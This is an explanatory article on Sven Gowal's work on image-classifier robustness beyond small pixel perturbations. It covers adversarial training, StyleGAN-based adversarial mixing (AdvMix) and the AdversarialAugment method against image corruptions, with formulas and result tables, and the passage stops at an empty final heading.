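# Sven Gowal's work on robustness beyond norm-bounded threat models

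## Why small pixel changes are too narrow a test

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "sloth" or "smiling". It is robust if it keeps giving the right label when the picture changes in a way that shouldn't affect the label. Much of the research on robustness since 2013 has dealt with one kind of change, slight adjustments to pixel values that a person would hardly see. Different lighting, make-up or a blurred lens can alter a picture far more, in ways that people notice but disregard.

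Sven Gowal, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked on robustness both to small pixel changes and to broader changes in images. Two papers are central to his work on the broader changes. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019, published at CVPR 2020), joint first authors Gowal and Chongli Qin and their colleagues trained classifiers on faces whose style a generative model had altered. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021, published at ICLR 2022), Dan Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, with Gowal as last author, tried to make classifiers withstand blur, noise and similar damage. Gowal had already spent years on small pixel changes when he argued that they were too narrow a test. Many of his earlier papers, going by the list in ML Anthology's *Gowal, Sven*, concern these changes and mathematical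 proofs about them.

### Average error and what it assumes

A network f has adjustable parameters θ. Given n training pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and a loss L that grows as a prediction gets worse, ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, and Gowal and colleagues call it nominal training. It works very well if the pictures the classifier is given in use are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training pictures. In that case, a low average loss on a large training set is good evidence of a low average loss later, but the guarantee doesn't hold otherwise.

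In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes a leading vision model that was given a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag and returned only the tag "material". Benchmark collections tend to contain clean, typical views of objects, but people with phones take unusual ones. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a distribution shift. The shift need not be large to matter. Both of the main papers cite work by Recht and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues in which classifiers for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, lost much of their accuracy when the pictures were collected differently.

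A shift does so much harm because minimizing average error rewards any feature that predicts the label in the training data. Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer, whom both papers also cite, raised this problem in the title of a 2017 study, "Gender-from-iris or gender-from-mascara?" Suppose that a network must tell women from men by photographs of their eyes, and that most women in the training set wear mascara. The network can lower its average error by relying on mascara as surely as by finding something in the iris, and nothing in the formula above favors the iris. A test set from the same pool of people won't expose the difference, which shows up when the network sees a woman without mascara. The link between mascara and the label is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not in general. Biased data collection often produces such links.

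### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

The other line of research began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that they could imperceptibly change a picture that a network classified correctly and get a wrong answer. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind post that Gowal co-wrote, includes a picture of a three-toed sloth that a classifier recognises with more than 99% confidence. When carefully calculated noise is added to the picture, the same classifier labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. No pixel changes by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 2 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

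Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", now applies it to any input that an attacker designs in order to make a model err. The apple in the bag qualifies, since Goodfellow went looking for a setting that would fool the model. Most papers have meant something narrower, and the narrowing happens in the threat model, the set of input changes that a classifier must withstand. Write δ for the list of amounts by which each pixel value moves. An ℓp norm condenses that list into one number:

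$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, the norm ‖δ‖p is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change δ. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest change to any single pixel value, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The permitted pictures form a "ball" around the original. The attacker receives a random picture from the data, may add any δ up to the limit, and wins if the model mislabels the result. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules, with one norm or another, in well over fifty papers on defences.

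### Training on the worst case

The standard defence changes the training objective to match. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has an inner and an outer part. The inner part finds, for each picture x with label y, the permitted change that increases the network's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the network to reduce its loss on these changed pictures, averaged over the data distribution 𝒟.

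Nobody can try every δ, so the inner part needs a search, usually projected gradient ascent (more often called projected gradient descent, or PGD, on the negative loss). The search starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Projection brings any values outside the ball back in; for the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original. The cycle then repeats. For example, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value that starts at its original and rises at every step reaches the limit on the fourth step. The fifth would take it 10/255 above the original, so clipping returns it to 8/255 above. After a set number of cycles, the search may restart from another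 random point, and it keeps the highest-loss picture it has found. The network then takes an ordinary training step on that picture, with the original label.

The search works only if the loss has a slope. A count of right and wrong answers has none, so the search uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

Such a search could easily miss the true worst case. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They could not rule out an isolated worse point, but they conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10,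 a set of small photographs in ten classes.

### What the ball leaves out

A common limit for photographs is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Brightening a whole photograph by 30 levels, as a slightly longer exposure might, changes every pixel by 30/255, nearly four times the limit, yet no person would change the label. A classifier can pass the test perfectly and still fail on the brightened photograph, because the test only includes changes within the limit.

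Raising ε to 30/255 would allow the brightened picture, but also an enormous number of others, because each pixel could then change by up to 30 levels independently of its neighbours. The network would have to withstand all of that noise just to handle one change in exposure. Other norms are no better suited. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, brightening every pixel by 30 levels has the same ℓ2 size as turning about fourteen black pixels white. Gilmer and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would notice an image shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images this is a large change in any ℓp norm. Mądry and colleagues had themselves suggested that later research explore fuller notions of perceptual similarity.

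Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real security setting in which an attacker would have to keep changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. Gowal and colleagues are concerned with failures that can occur even without an attacker, and they treat the imperceptible perturbation as "just one form of spurious correlation". On that view, the sloth and the mascara are the same kind of failure, and a method that finds one might find the other if it searched a different set of changes. A few months earlier, Kohli and colleagues had reported that adversarial search was useful in practice for testing agents that learn by trial and error. Within minutes, it found failures that random testing would have taken days to uncover, including failures that arise naturally. Their post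 calls small perturbations "an excellent testbed" and lists a broader scope for adversarial examples among the directions they wanted to pursue.

The two main papers also criticise training on norm balls because it often makes a classifier less accurate on unmodified pictures. Gowal and colleagues measured this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as smiling. On the hardest of four attributes, nominal training reached 78.05% accuracy, while adversarial training reached 76.61% with ε = 4/255 and 74.39% with ε = 8/255. The paper describes the loss as consistent, which is a little strong, because accuracy on smiling rose from 90.22% to 91.11% at ε = 4/255 before falling to 89.29% at ε = 8/255. Accuracy fell in the other seven comparisons. Whether the added robustness justifies this loss depends on how often attacks occur. For one defence on ImageNet,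 Goodfellow calculated that the defended network was the better choice only if adversarial examples made up at least about 7.1% of its inputs, which is a high share for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs.

Both papers object to the alternative of training on pictures with chosen changes, such as blur and noise. They argue that the network then memorises those corruptions and fails on new ones, and they cite experiments by Vasiljevic and colleagues and by Geirhos and colleagues. Calian and colleagues qualify this in their review of earlier work, where they note that some forms of augmentation (adding altered copies to the training data) do help against corruptions that were not in training. But most of these methods aim at good average performance, and the resulting models remain vulnerable to harsher, adversarial shifts.

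### What the ball is good for

The norm ball is still a reasonable choice, mainly because the right answer is known. Scoring a classifier on an altered picture requires the correct label, and paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. If ε is small enough, the altered picture keeps the original's label. Goodfellow adds that the limit is meant to preserve the label, not to make the change invisible, and that researchers should make ε as large as they can without changing the class. Goodfellow also calls this setup a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult.

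A precise set also permits guarantees. If the inner maximum in the training objective is small for a given picture, no permitted change can do much harm, whatever method an attacker uses. A search can only suggest that the maximum is small, since it may have missed something, but a proof can establish it. The shape of the ℓ∞ ball makes such a proof easier, because the ball is a box with one interval per pixel. The method that Kohli and colleagues describe pushes these intervals through the network layer by layer until they bound every output the network could give. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes attacks as lower bounds on the worst case and certificates as upper bounds. It is much harder to define a box that contains every plausible change of lighting and nothing else than to define the ℓ∞ ball.

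A shared test also lets researchers compare results. In *A Perspective on Adversarial Robustness*, a talk on the state of the field, Gowal reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255 had risen from 44% to 66% since the work of Mądry and colleagues. This comparison is meaningful only because many groups had accepted the same data, norm and limit. Even with such exact rules, researchers often overestimated robustness. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported, and Kohli and colleagues mention models that looked robust against weak attacks but fell to essentially 0% against strong ones. Vaguer rules could make such errors more likely. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial research with language models, makes that argument about its own field, where the problems are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate,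 while the ℓp problem itself remains largely unsolved.

Robustness researchers still use the norm ball. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes a replacement but acknowledges that the ball is easy to evaluate and to project onto. It also notes that progress on the main public leaderboard has levelled off. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines its problem with the same norms and the same inner maximisation.

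### Earlier ways out of the ball

The min-max objective does not depend on the norm, so the norm ball can be replaced by any set of changes that can be searched and that preserve the label. Slides for a lecture at MIT CSAIL list rotations and translations among the candidates, with the remark "This choice is important (but we put it aside)".

Some researchers had looked beyond small pixel changes. Engstrom et al. and Kanbak et al. studied rotations and translations, which can be fully specified with a few numbers. Others used generative models, networks that produce images, to make changes that nobody has a formula for. Baluja and Fischer trained networks to produce adversarial examples. Song et al. and Xiao et al. used pre-trained image generators to alter digits, house numbers and faces in meaningful ways. Qiu et al. used a generator to interpolate between attributes.

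Gowal and colleagues accepted that such perturbations were possible and asked what effect training on them would have. They found little or no work showing that a classifier was robust to large, plausible changes in details that don't affect an image's meaning. Jalal and colleagues had trained with a generative model but kept each altered image close to its original, which excluded many of these larger changes. Methods from research on causality, such as invariant risk minimisation by Arjovsky and colleagues, made classifiers less dependent on spurious correlations, but they required training data collected under different conditions and annotated with those conditions. As far as Gowal and colleagues knew, nobody had compared searching for the worst semantic change with picking such changes at random, so it was unclear whether the search was worth the extra effort.

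## Adversarial mixing: training on faces with altered style

Gowal and colleagues called their method Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations, or AdvMix. It keeps the inner and outer parts of adversarial training, but replaces the norm ball with a set 𝒯 of transformations that should leave the label as it was. The quantity to minimise is the semantic adversarial risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L(f_\theta(t(x)), y)\Big]$$

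AdvMix gets these transformations from a generative model, by changing some of its latents, the internal numbers from which it produces a picture.

### Splitting the latents

Suppose that an ideal generator, dec, can produce every picture from latents in two parts, so that x = dec(z∥, z⊥), and that the label depends only on z∥:

$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel)$$

The set 𝒯 then contains every change that keeps z∥ and swaps z⊥ for another permitted value. For a handwritten digit, z∥ might hold the shape and z⊥ the colour of the ink. Researchers call latents disentangled when separate parts control separate properties in this way. The method assumes that z⊥ carries no information about the label, so every altered picture keeps its original label, as it does in a norm ball with a small ε. If this assumption fails, the search can find pictures whose true label has changed,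 and the network then trains on wrong labels.

Gowal and colleagues used StyleGAN, a generator with roughly this property. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) designed it to produce realistic faces and described it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. StyleGAN converts 512 random numbers into 512 others, then builds a picture in 18 layers, two at each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024 pixels. Each layer receives its own "style", a set of numbers that rescales the layer's features. Every layer first normalises its features, so each style acts on only one layer before the next style overrides it. During training, Karras and colleagues generated many of the pictures from two sets of random numbers, switching between them at a random layer, so that the network could not rely on neighbouring styles coming from the same set.

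After such training, a user can combine the early styles from one face with the late styles from another. The styles at 4×4 and 8×8 transfer pose, face shape and eyeglasses. The styles at 16×16 and 32×32 affect smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and the finer ones mainly affect the colour scheme and microstructure.

Gowal and colleagues used the coarse styles as z∥ and the fine styles as z⊥. For faces, they started the fine styles at 128×128. They shrank every picture to 64×64 before classifying it, which must have removed most of the microstructure. The changes that reached the classifier were therefore probably in colour, such as skin tone, make-up and lighting.

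### From a photograph to its worst variant

A training photograph comes as pixels, so AdvMix must first find latents that reproduce it. The encoder starts from average latents and adjusts them by gradient descent, for 2,000 steps in the published code, until the generated face matches the photograph. It compares the two images pixel by pixel and with a perceptual loss, which measures the difference between their activations in VGG-16, a pretrained image classifier.

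Several sets of latents can produce the same face, and not all of them mix well with another face's style. The encoder therefore also uses a mixing loss. At every step, the encoder gives the face a random fine style, and the loss penalises the latents if the result's activations are far from those of the original photograph. Each data set needs to be encoded only once.

The search for a bad variant starts by drawing random latents and keeping their fine part as the starting style. It combines this style with the photograph's own coarse part to generate a face. It then runs projected gradient ascent on the fine style instead of on pixels, passing the gradient back through both the classifier and the generator. Each of the seven steps moves every number in the style by 0.005, and clipping keeps each number within 0.03 of its starting value. In training, the search tries five random starts.

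AdvMix thus still uses a norm ball, but a small one around each random style. The random starts provide the large changes, and the gradient steps refine them. Starting from random draws also keeps the faces plausible. StyleGAN's inputs are drawn from a normal distribution in 512 dimensions, where nearly all draws lie about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the origin. The generator has learned to make faces from that region, which an unrestricted gradient search could leave.

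### Mixup, invariant risk minimisation and RandMix

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, had proposed a much simpler way of combining two training pictures A and B. They blend the pixels in a random proportion λ and blend the labels in the same proportion, whereas AdvMix combines latents and keeps A's label:

$$\text{mixup:}\quad \tilde{x} = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)x_B,\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

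$$\text{AdvMix:}\quad \tilde{x} = \mathrm{dec}(z_{A\parallel}, z_{B\perp}),\qquad \tilde{y} = y_A$$

Mixup takes a few lines of code and needs no generator, and it reduced one network's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. But a blend of two faces looks like a double exposure, and Gowal and colleagues found that mixup did poorly when colour was a misleading clue. This is expected, because if threes are green and fives are blue, a blend that is 70% three is also 70% green, so colour still predicts the label.

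Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) deals with misleading clues without generating pictures. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier that has learned to label green landscapes as cows. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pastures, and 90% in another's. IRM looks for a representation of the pictures for which the same final classifier is optimal in both countries. A representation based on the animal's shape can meet this condition, but one that includes the grass can't, because grass is a better clue in one country than in the other.

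Gowal and colleagues describe IRM as minimising the risk in the worst of several environments, and AdvMix as doing the same with every choice of z⊥ as an environment. This description fits the goal of Arjovsky and colleagues, which is low error in the worst of all possible environments, but not their method. They prove, under technical conditions, that minimising the worst error over the training environments leads to a solution that training on some weighted average of the errors would also give, and they argue that such training would never find the invariance. For example, grass predicts cows in both countries, so it also predicts them in any weighting of the two.

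AdvMix can avoid this objection if its generator can put any style on any face, because style then no longer predicts the label among the pictures AdvMix searches. AdvMix relies on the assumption about z⊥, whereas IRM requires data from labelled environments. Even with such data, IRM can fail. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that, on a set of coloured digits, IRM did no better than ordinary training with either of two ways of dividing the data into environments.

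None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the search, so Gowal and colleagues trained a version called RandMix. It uses the same generator and the same assumption about the latents, but it gives each picture a random fine style instead of searching for one, and trains on the result.

### Coloured digits

The first experiments used Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the authors coloured. In the training set, each digit had its own mean colour, and the colours of individual images varied around that mean by an adjustable amount. In the test set, any digit could have any colour, so a network that classified digits by colour would do well in training and badly in the test. The authors trained StyleGAN only on the training set and used the styles at its last resolution, 32×32, as the fine style.

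RandMix and AdvMix beat nominal training, mixup and pixel-level adversarial training at every level of colour variation. Pixel-level adversarial training did better than nominal training and mixup because the ℓ∞ ball allows slight changes of colour. RandMix (99.11%) and AdvMix (99.19%) performed similarly because the generator produced all the colours about equally often.

To separate the two, the authors skewed the generator's training data. When most of it was images of the digit 0, and so of one colour, RandMix reached 97.63% and AdvMix 98.79%. They attributed the small gap to the fact that all the colours contain some red, green and blue, so a network learns about one colour from another. For a harsher test, they allowed only red, green and blue digits, replaced the convolutional network with a linear classifier, and trained the generator mostly on red digits.

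| Generator's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

When the generator seldom produces green or blue digits, RandMix rarely trains on them, while AdvMix finds them by searching for digits the classifier gets wrong. With an unbiased generator, though, RandMix is about 3.5 points more accurate. Gowal and colleagues suggest that unstable adversarial training may explain this. The search therefore helps when some variants are rare, but it loses some accuracy if they are common.

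The gradient steps probably contribute something beyond the five random starts, although the authors did not report the two parts separately. If the 99.9% red generator reproduces its training data, five starts include a green or blue one for only about one digit in 200. RandMix with the 99% red generator draws such a colour twice as often, for one digit in 100, but scores 83.18%, against 85.00% for adversarial mixing with the 99.9% red generator.

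### Faces

On CelebA, the authors trained classifiers for four attributes, using a pretrained StyleGAN and the unmodified photographs. They named only one attribute, smiling, and withheld the other three because of their "sensitive connotation". They measured accuracy on unmodified test photographs and then under a semantic attack, which searched for a misclassified variant of each photograph. A photograph counted as correct only if the search found none. The table gives accuracy on unmodified photographs before the slash and accuracy under attack after it. CutMix, which the authors included for comparison, pastes part of one picture into another.

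| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 96.49% / 40.35% | 90.22% / 18.60% | 83.52% / 3.31% | 78.05% / 0.23% |
| Mixup | 97.22% / 50.48% | 90.95% / 30.49% | 85.16% / 3.51% | 76.80% / 0.03% |
| CutMix | 97.18% / 32.86% | 90.88% / 15.46% | 85.67% / 1.47% | 78.50% / 0.19% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 95.34% / 48.91% | 91.11% / 60.93% | 81.43% / 52.92% | 76.61% / 9.74% |
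| RandMix | 96.70% / 39.41% | 90.36% / 23.51% | 84.49% / 3.19% | 76.41% / 0.42% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% / 84.29% | 92.29% / 74.55% | 85.65% / 69.55% | 79.47% / 47.95% |

The paper's abstract reports a 21% cut in the error rate of a smile detector. This cut is relative, since accuracy on smiling rose from 90.22% to 92.29% and error therefore fell from 9.78% to 7.71%. The relative cut was 30% on attribute 1, 13% on attribute 3 and 6% on attribute 4. On smiling, AdvMix's error was 13% lower than that of the best of the other methods, adversarial training with ε = 4/255.

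The altered faces also hint at what the nominal smile detector had learned. In the paper's appendix, Gowal and colleagues show five generated faces that the detector classified as not smiling, and AdvMix changed the classification of four of them. Brighter skin and rosy cheeks tended to make the detector classify a face as smiling. Gowal and colleagues think this is because these variants look like flash photographs, in which people smile more often. That would be a spurious correlation like the one with mascara, though five pictures are too few to establish it.

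AdvMix beat nominal training on unmodified photographs for all four attributes, and the authors conclude that accuracy is "not necessarily at odds with robustness". The figures support this for changes of fine style. CutMix beat AdvMix by 0.02 points on attribute 3, but the table gives one figure per method and no spread over repeated runs, so a gap this small is not evidence that CutMix is better.

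It is less clear why AdvMix did better on unaltered photographs. Gowal and colleagues suspect a slight shift in fine style between CelebA's training and test sets. RandMix also added variety to the training pictures but lost 1.64 points on attribute 4, so variety alone seems less likely to explain the gain.

### How much the attack figures prove

The gains under attack are much larger, but the attack uses the same search as AdvMix's training, with ten random starts instead of five and 20 steps instead of seven. Both searches make the same kind of fine-style changes within a radius of 0.03. The 74.55% on smiling therefore measures resistance to the kind of change used in training. It does not show how the classifier would handle variants from a different generator or photographs from another source, which is what "in the wild" in the paper's title suggests.

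Pixel-level adversarial training, which never used StyleGAN's variants, still reached 60.93% on smiling under the semantic attack, and 62.71% on attribute 3 with ε = 8/255. Training within norm balls gave a good part of the protection on these two attributes but little on attribute 4.

Because the attributes aren't named, it is hard to check the assumption that changing a face's style leaves its label unchanged. A smile probably survives a change of colouring, but a classifier of hair colour or make-up has to rely on colouring. The attack brought nominal accuracy on attribute 4 down to 0.23%. Without the attribute's name, a reader can't tell whether the network relied almost entirely on irrelevant style or whether the attack changed the true label of some faces, in which case some answers counted as errors were correct.

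The theory of disentanglement offers no general guarantee either. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that latents with independent components can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new component depends on every old one, while the distribution of the pictures stays the same. Pictures alone therefore cannot show whether a method has found the original latents or a scrambled version. In experiments with more than 12,000 models, mostly variants of a different kind of generator from StyleGAN, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels.

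Locatello and colleagues add that disentanglement may still succeed in practice if the model's design suits the structure of the data. StyleGAN's design helps because its layers work at different resolutions, which separates coarse features from fine ones. This separation doesn't guarantee that fine detail is irrelevant to a particular label, so a person has to judge that for each task.

Gowal and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, writing that finding a suitable representation "is rarely possible" because people do not always know which variations should affect the label. They hope for generators that cover more of the variation in real pictures. They also note that someone could use AdvMix to make a classifier more biased, although they think other methods would do that better.

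### Later work

Researchers soon found ways to avoid splitting the latents. Calian and colleagues did so in AdA. In *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (2021), Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues searched over attributes that users specified as ones that might change, such as an object's size or a digit's rotation.

In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained face-recognition networks on adversarial edits from StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN, then tested them against DiffPrivate, an attack that uses a different kind of generator and played no part in the training. The AdvMix paper lacked such a test. The StyleGAN3 edits may change any of the latents, but the total change is limited in ℓ2 size so that the face stays recognisable as the same person.

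Under a medium-strength DiffPrivate attack (norm 4), one undefended network was 71.8% accurate on the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark, and its StyleAT version was 86.6% accurate. On VGG-Face, the figures were 30.3% and 41.9%. Accuracy on unaltered faces did not fall in either case. At the strongest setting, the gain on VGG-Face shrank to 0.7 percentage points, but people found those faces much harder to match, so the correct labels are in doubt.

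Some of the gain comes from resisting pixel noise rather than semantic change. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible pixel noise to its visible edits, so StyleAT includes some pixel-level adversarial training. This training raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, but changed accuracy against their own StyleGAN3 attack by only about one point. StyleAT also takes a lot of compute, with about nine GPU-days of preparation and then four days on eight GPUs for each network.

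Generated variants do not always help when they serve only as extra data. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. They cut out each bird and had a generative model repaint the background, using the bird's outline instead of split latents to separate what stays fixed from what changes. With ordinary training, they report 70.8% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

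Training on the repainted pictures with GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to the worst groups, raised this to 89.6%. It reached 92.5% when the researchers first taught the network to represent the same bird similarly on different backgrounds. But GroupDRO without any repainted pictures scored 91.6% in their table, so the pictures brought no visible benefit until the training objective explicitly used them.

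For *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), researchers trained generators on chest X-rays sampled so that the patient's sex strongly predicted pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Images from these generators improved a classifier at every level of bias the researchers tried. This is more encouraging than the Color-MNIST result for RandMix, which might suggest that a generator trained on biased data is of little use without a search.

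In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), generated views of radar images improved accuracy both under attack and on unaltered images, with no trade-off between the two. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), generated images also improved adversarial training against norm-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

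Recent methods also check whether each picture's label survives the change, instead of assuming that it does. In the method of *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), a "teacher", which may be a person or another model, checks whether each generated change altered the feature that determines the label. If it did not, the method adds the picture to the training set with its original label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a similar procedure and includes a control in which the teacher accepts or rejects pictures at random. This control shows whether any improvement comes from the checking or just from having more pictures.

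## AdversarialAugment: training against image corruptions

Calian and colleagues designed AdversarialAugment (AdA) to help classifiers withstand common corruptions, the damage that cameras, weather and file formats do to images. A generator of clean faces rarely reproduces this damage. Unlike AdvMix, AdA doesn't need disentangled latents, so it can work with almost any pretrained image-to-image network.

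### Fifteen corruptions and one score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests, which use 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. ImageNet-C applies each corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five severities, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the tests are meant to measure how a classifier performs on corruptions it hasn't seen in training.

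Mean corruption error, or mCE, sums up the results. On CIFAR-10-C it is simply the error rate averaged over all corruptions and severities. On ImageNet-C, researchers first divide the errors E on each corruption c, summed over severities s, by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, since some corruptions are harder than others:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

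If a classifier mislabels 40% of foggy pictures and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the classifier's corruption error for fog is 50%. An ImageNet-C score of 80% therefore means that a classifier makes roughly four fifths as many errors as AlexNet, not that it mislabels four fifths of the pictures. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7%, mostly because it was more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the extra error due to corruption had hardly changed since AlexNet.

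### AugMix and DeepAugment

Because mCE is an average, the obvious way to lower it is to train on a wide variety of random changes. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) does this with simple image operations. It makes three altered copies of a picture, each made with a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels. It blends the copies in random proportions and then blends the result with the original. This keeps the picture recognisable, which a long chain of operations might not. To keep the test fair, the researchers left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness.

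AugMix also trains the network to give similar answers for the original and two such blends. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the three pictures and M is their average, the loss is:

$$L(p_0, y) + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, weighted by λ. It is zero when the three predictions agree and grows as they differ more. AugMix reduced one network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.5% to 10.9%.

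Hendrycks and other colleagues introduced DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). DeepAugment passes training images through two networks: EDSR, which increases image resolution, and CAE, which compresses and reconstructs images. As it does so, it randomly distorts the networks' weights and activations, for instance by flipping signs or setting values to zero. People had to write these distortions by hand, 17 for EDSR and nine for CAE. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), neither AugMix nor DeepAugment uses any of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Together they reduced ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C to 53.6%.

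AugMix and DeepAugment aim for good average performance, and Calian and colleagues found that neither gave much protection against a search for the worst case. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their AugMix classifier had 0.13% accuracy and their DeepAugment classifier had 3.46%. AdversarialAugment (AdA) combines adversarial training's search for the worst case with the wider range of changes that image-to-image networks can make.

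### A search over weights

AdA minimises what Calian and colleagues call the corrupted adversarial risk. Let c be a pretrained image-to-image network, the corruption network, with weights φ, and let δ be a change to those weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{2,\phi}\le\nu} L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_{2,\phi}=\max_i \frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}$$

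The index i runs over the network's layers, so ν limits the change to each layer to a fraction of the norm of its weights. With ν = 0.015, a layer whose weights have norm 10 can change by at most 0.15 in norm. AdA still uses a norm ball, but around a network's weights instead of an image's pixels.

For each training picture, AdA starts with a small random change to every layer of the corruption network and passes the picture through it. It then runs projected gradient ascent on that network's weights, backpropagating through both the classifier and the corruption network. If a step brings the change in the example layer to 0.20, AdA multiplies the whole change by 0.75 to bring it back to 0.15. AdA takes ten steps on CIFAR-10 and three larger ones on ImageNet to save computation.

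The resulting picture must still show the same object. Calian and colleagues therefore used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to help choose a radius ν that would produce varied pictures without destroying their meaning. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. When a picture still differs too much from the original, AdA blends the two, keeping as much of the corruption as a fixed SSIM limit allows. The classifier then trains on this picture with the original label. Because SSIM measures resemblance rather than meaning, the method still assumes that the label is correct.

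The experiments used four corruption networks. EDSR and CAE came from DeepAugment. Gowal and his coauthors trained the other two, a U-Net that fills in missing pixels and a VQ-VAE that rebuilds a picture from a limited set of codes.

Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT), by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, had also tried to go beyond the ordinary norm ball. It alters pixels directly and limits the change by LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network to approximate how different two pictures look to people. PAT needs repeated passes through that network to bring a picture back within the LPIPS limit, whereas AdA only rescales weights. PAT's best model had an mCE of 23.54% on CIFAR-10-C, well behind AugMix. It was much better against pixel attacks, with 28.7% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

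### What the theory assumes

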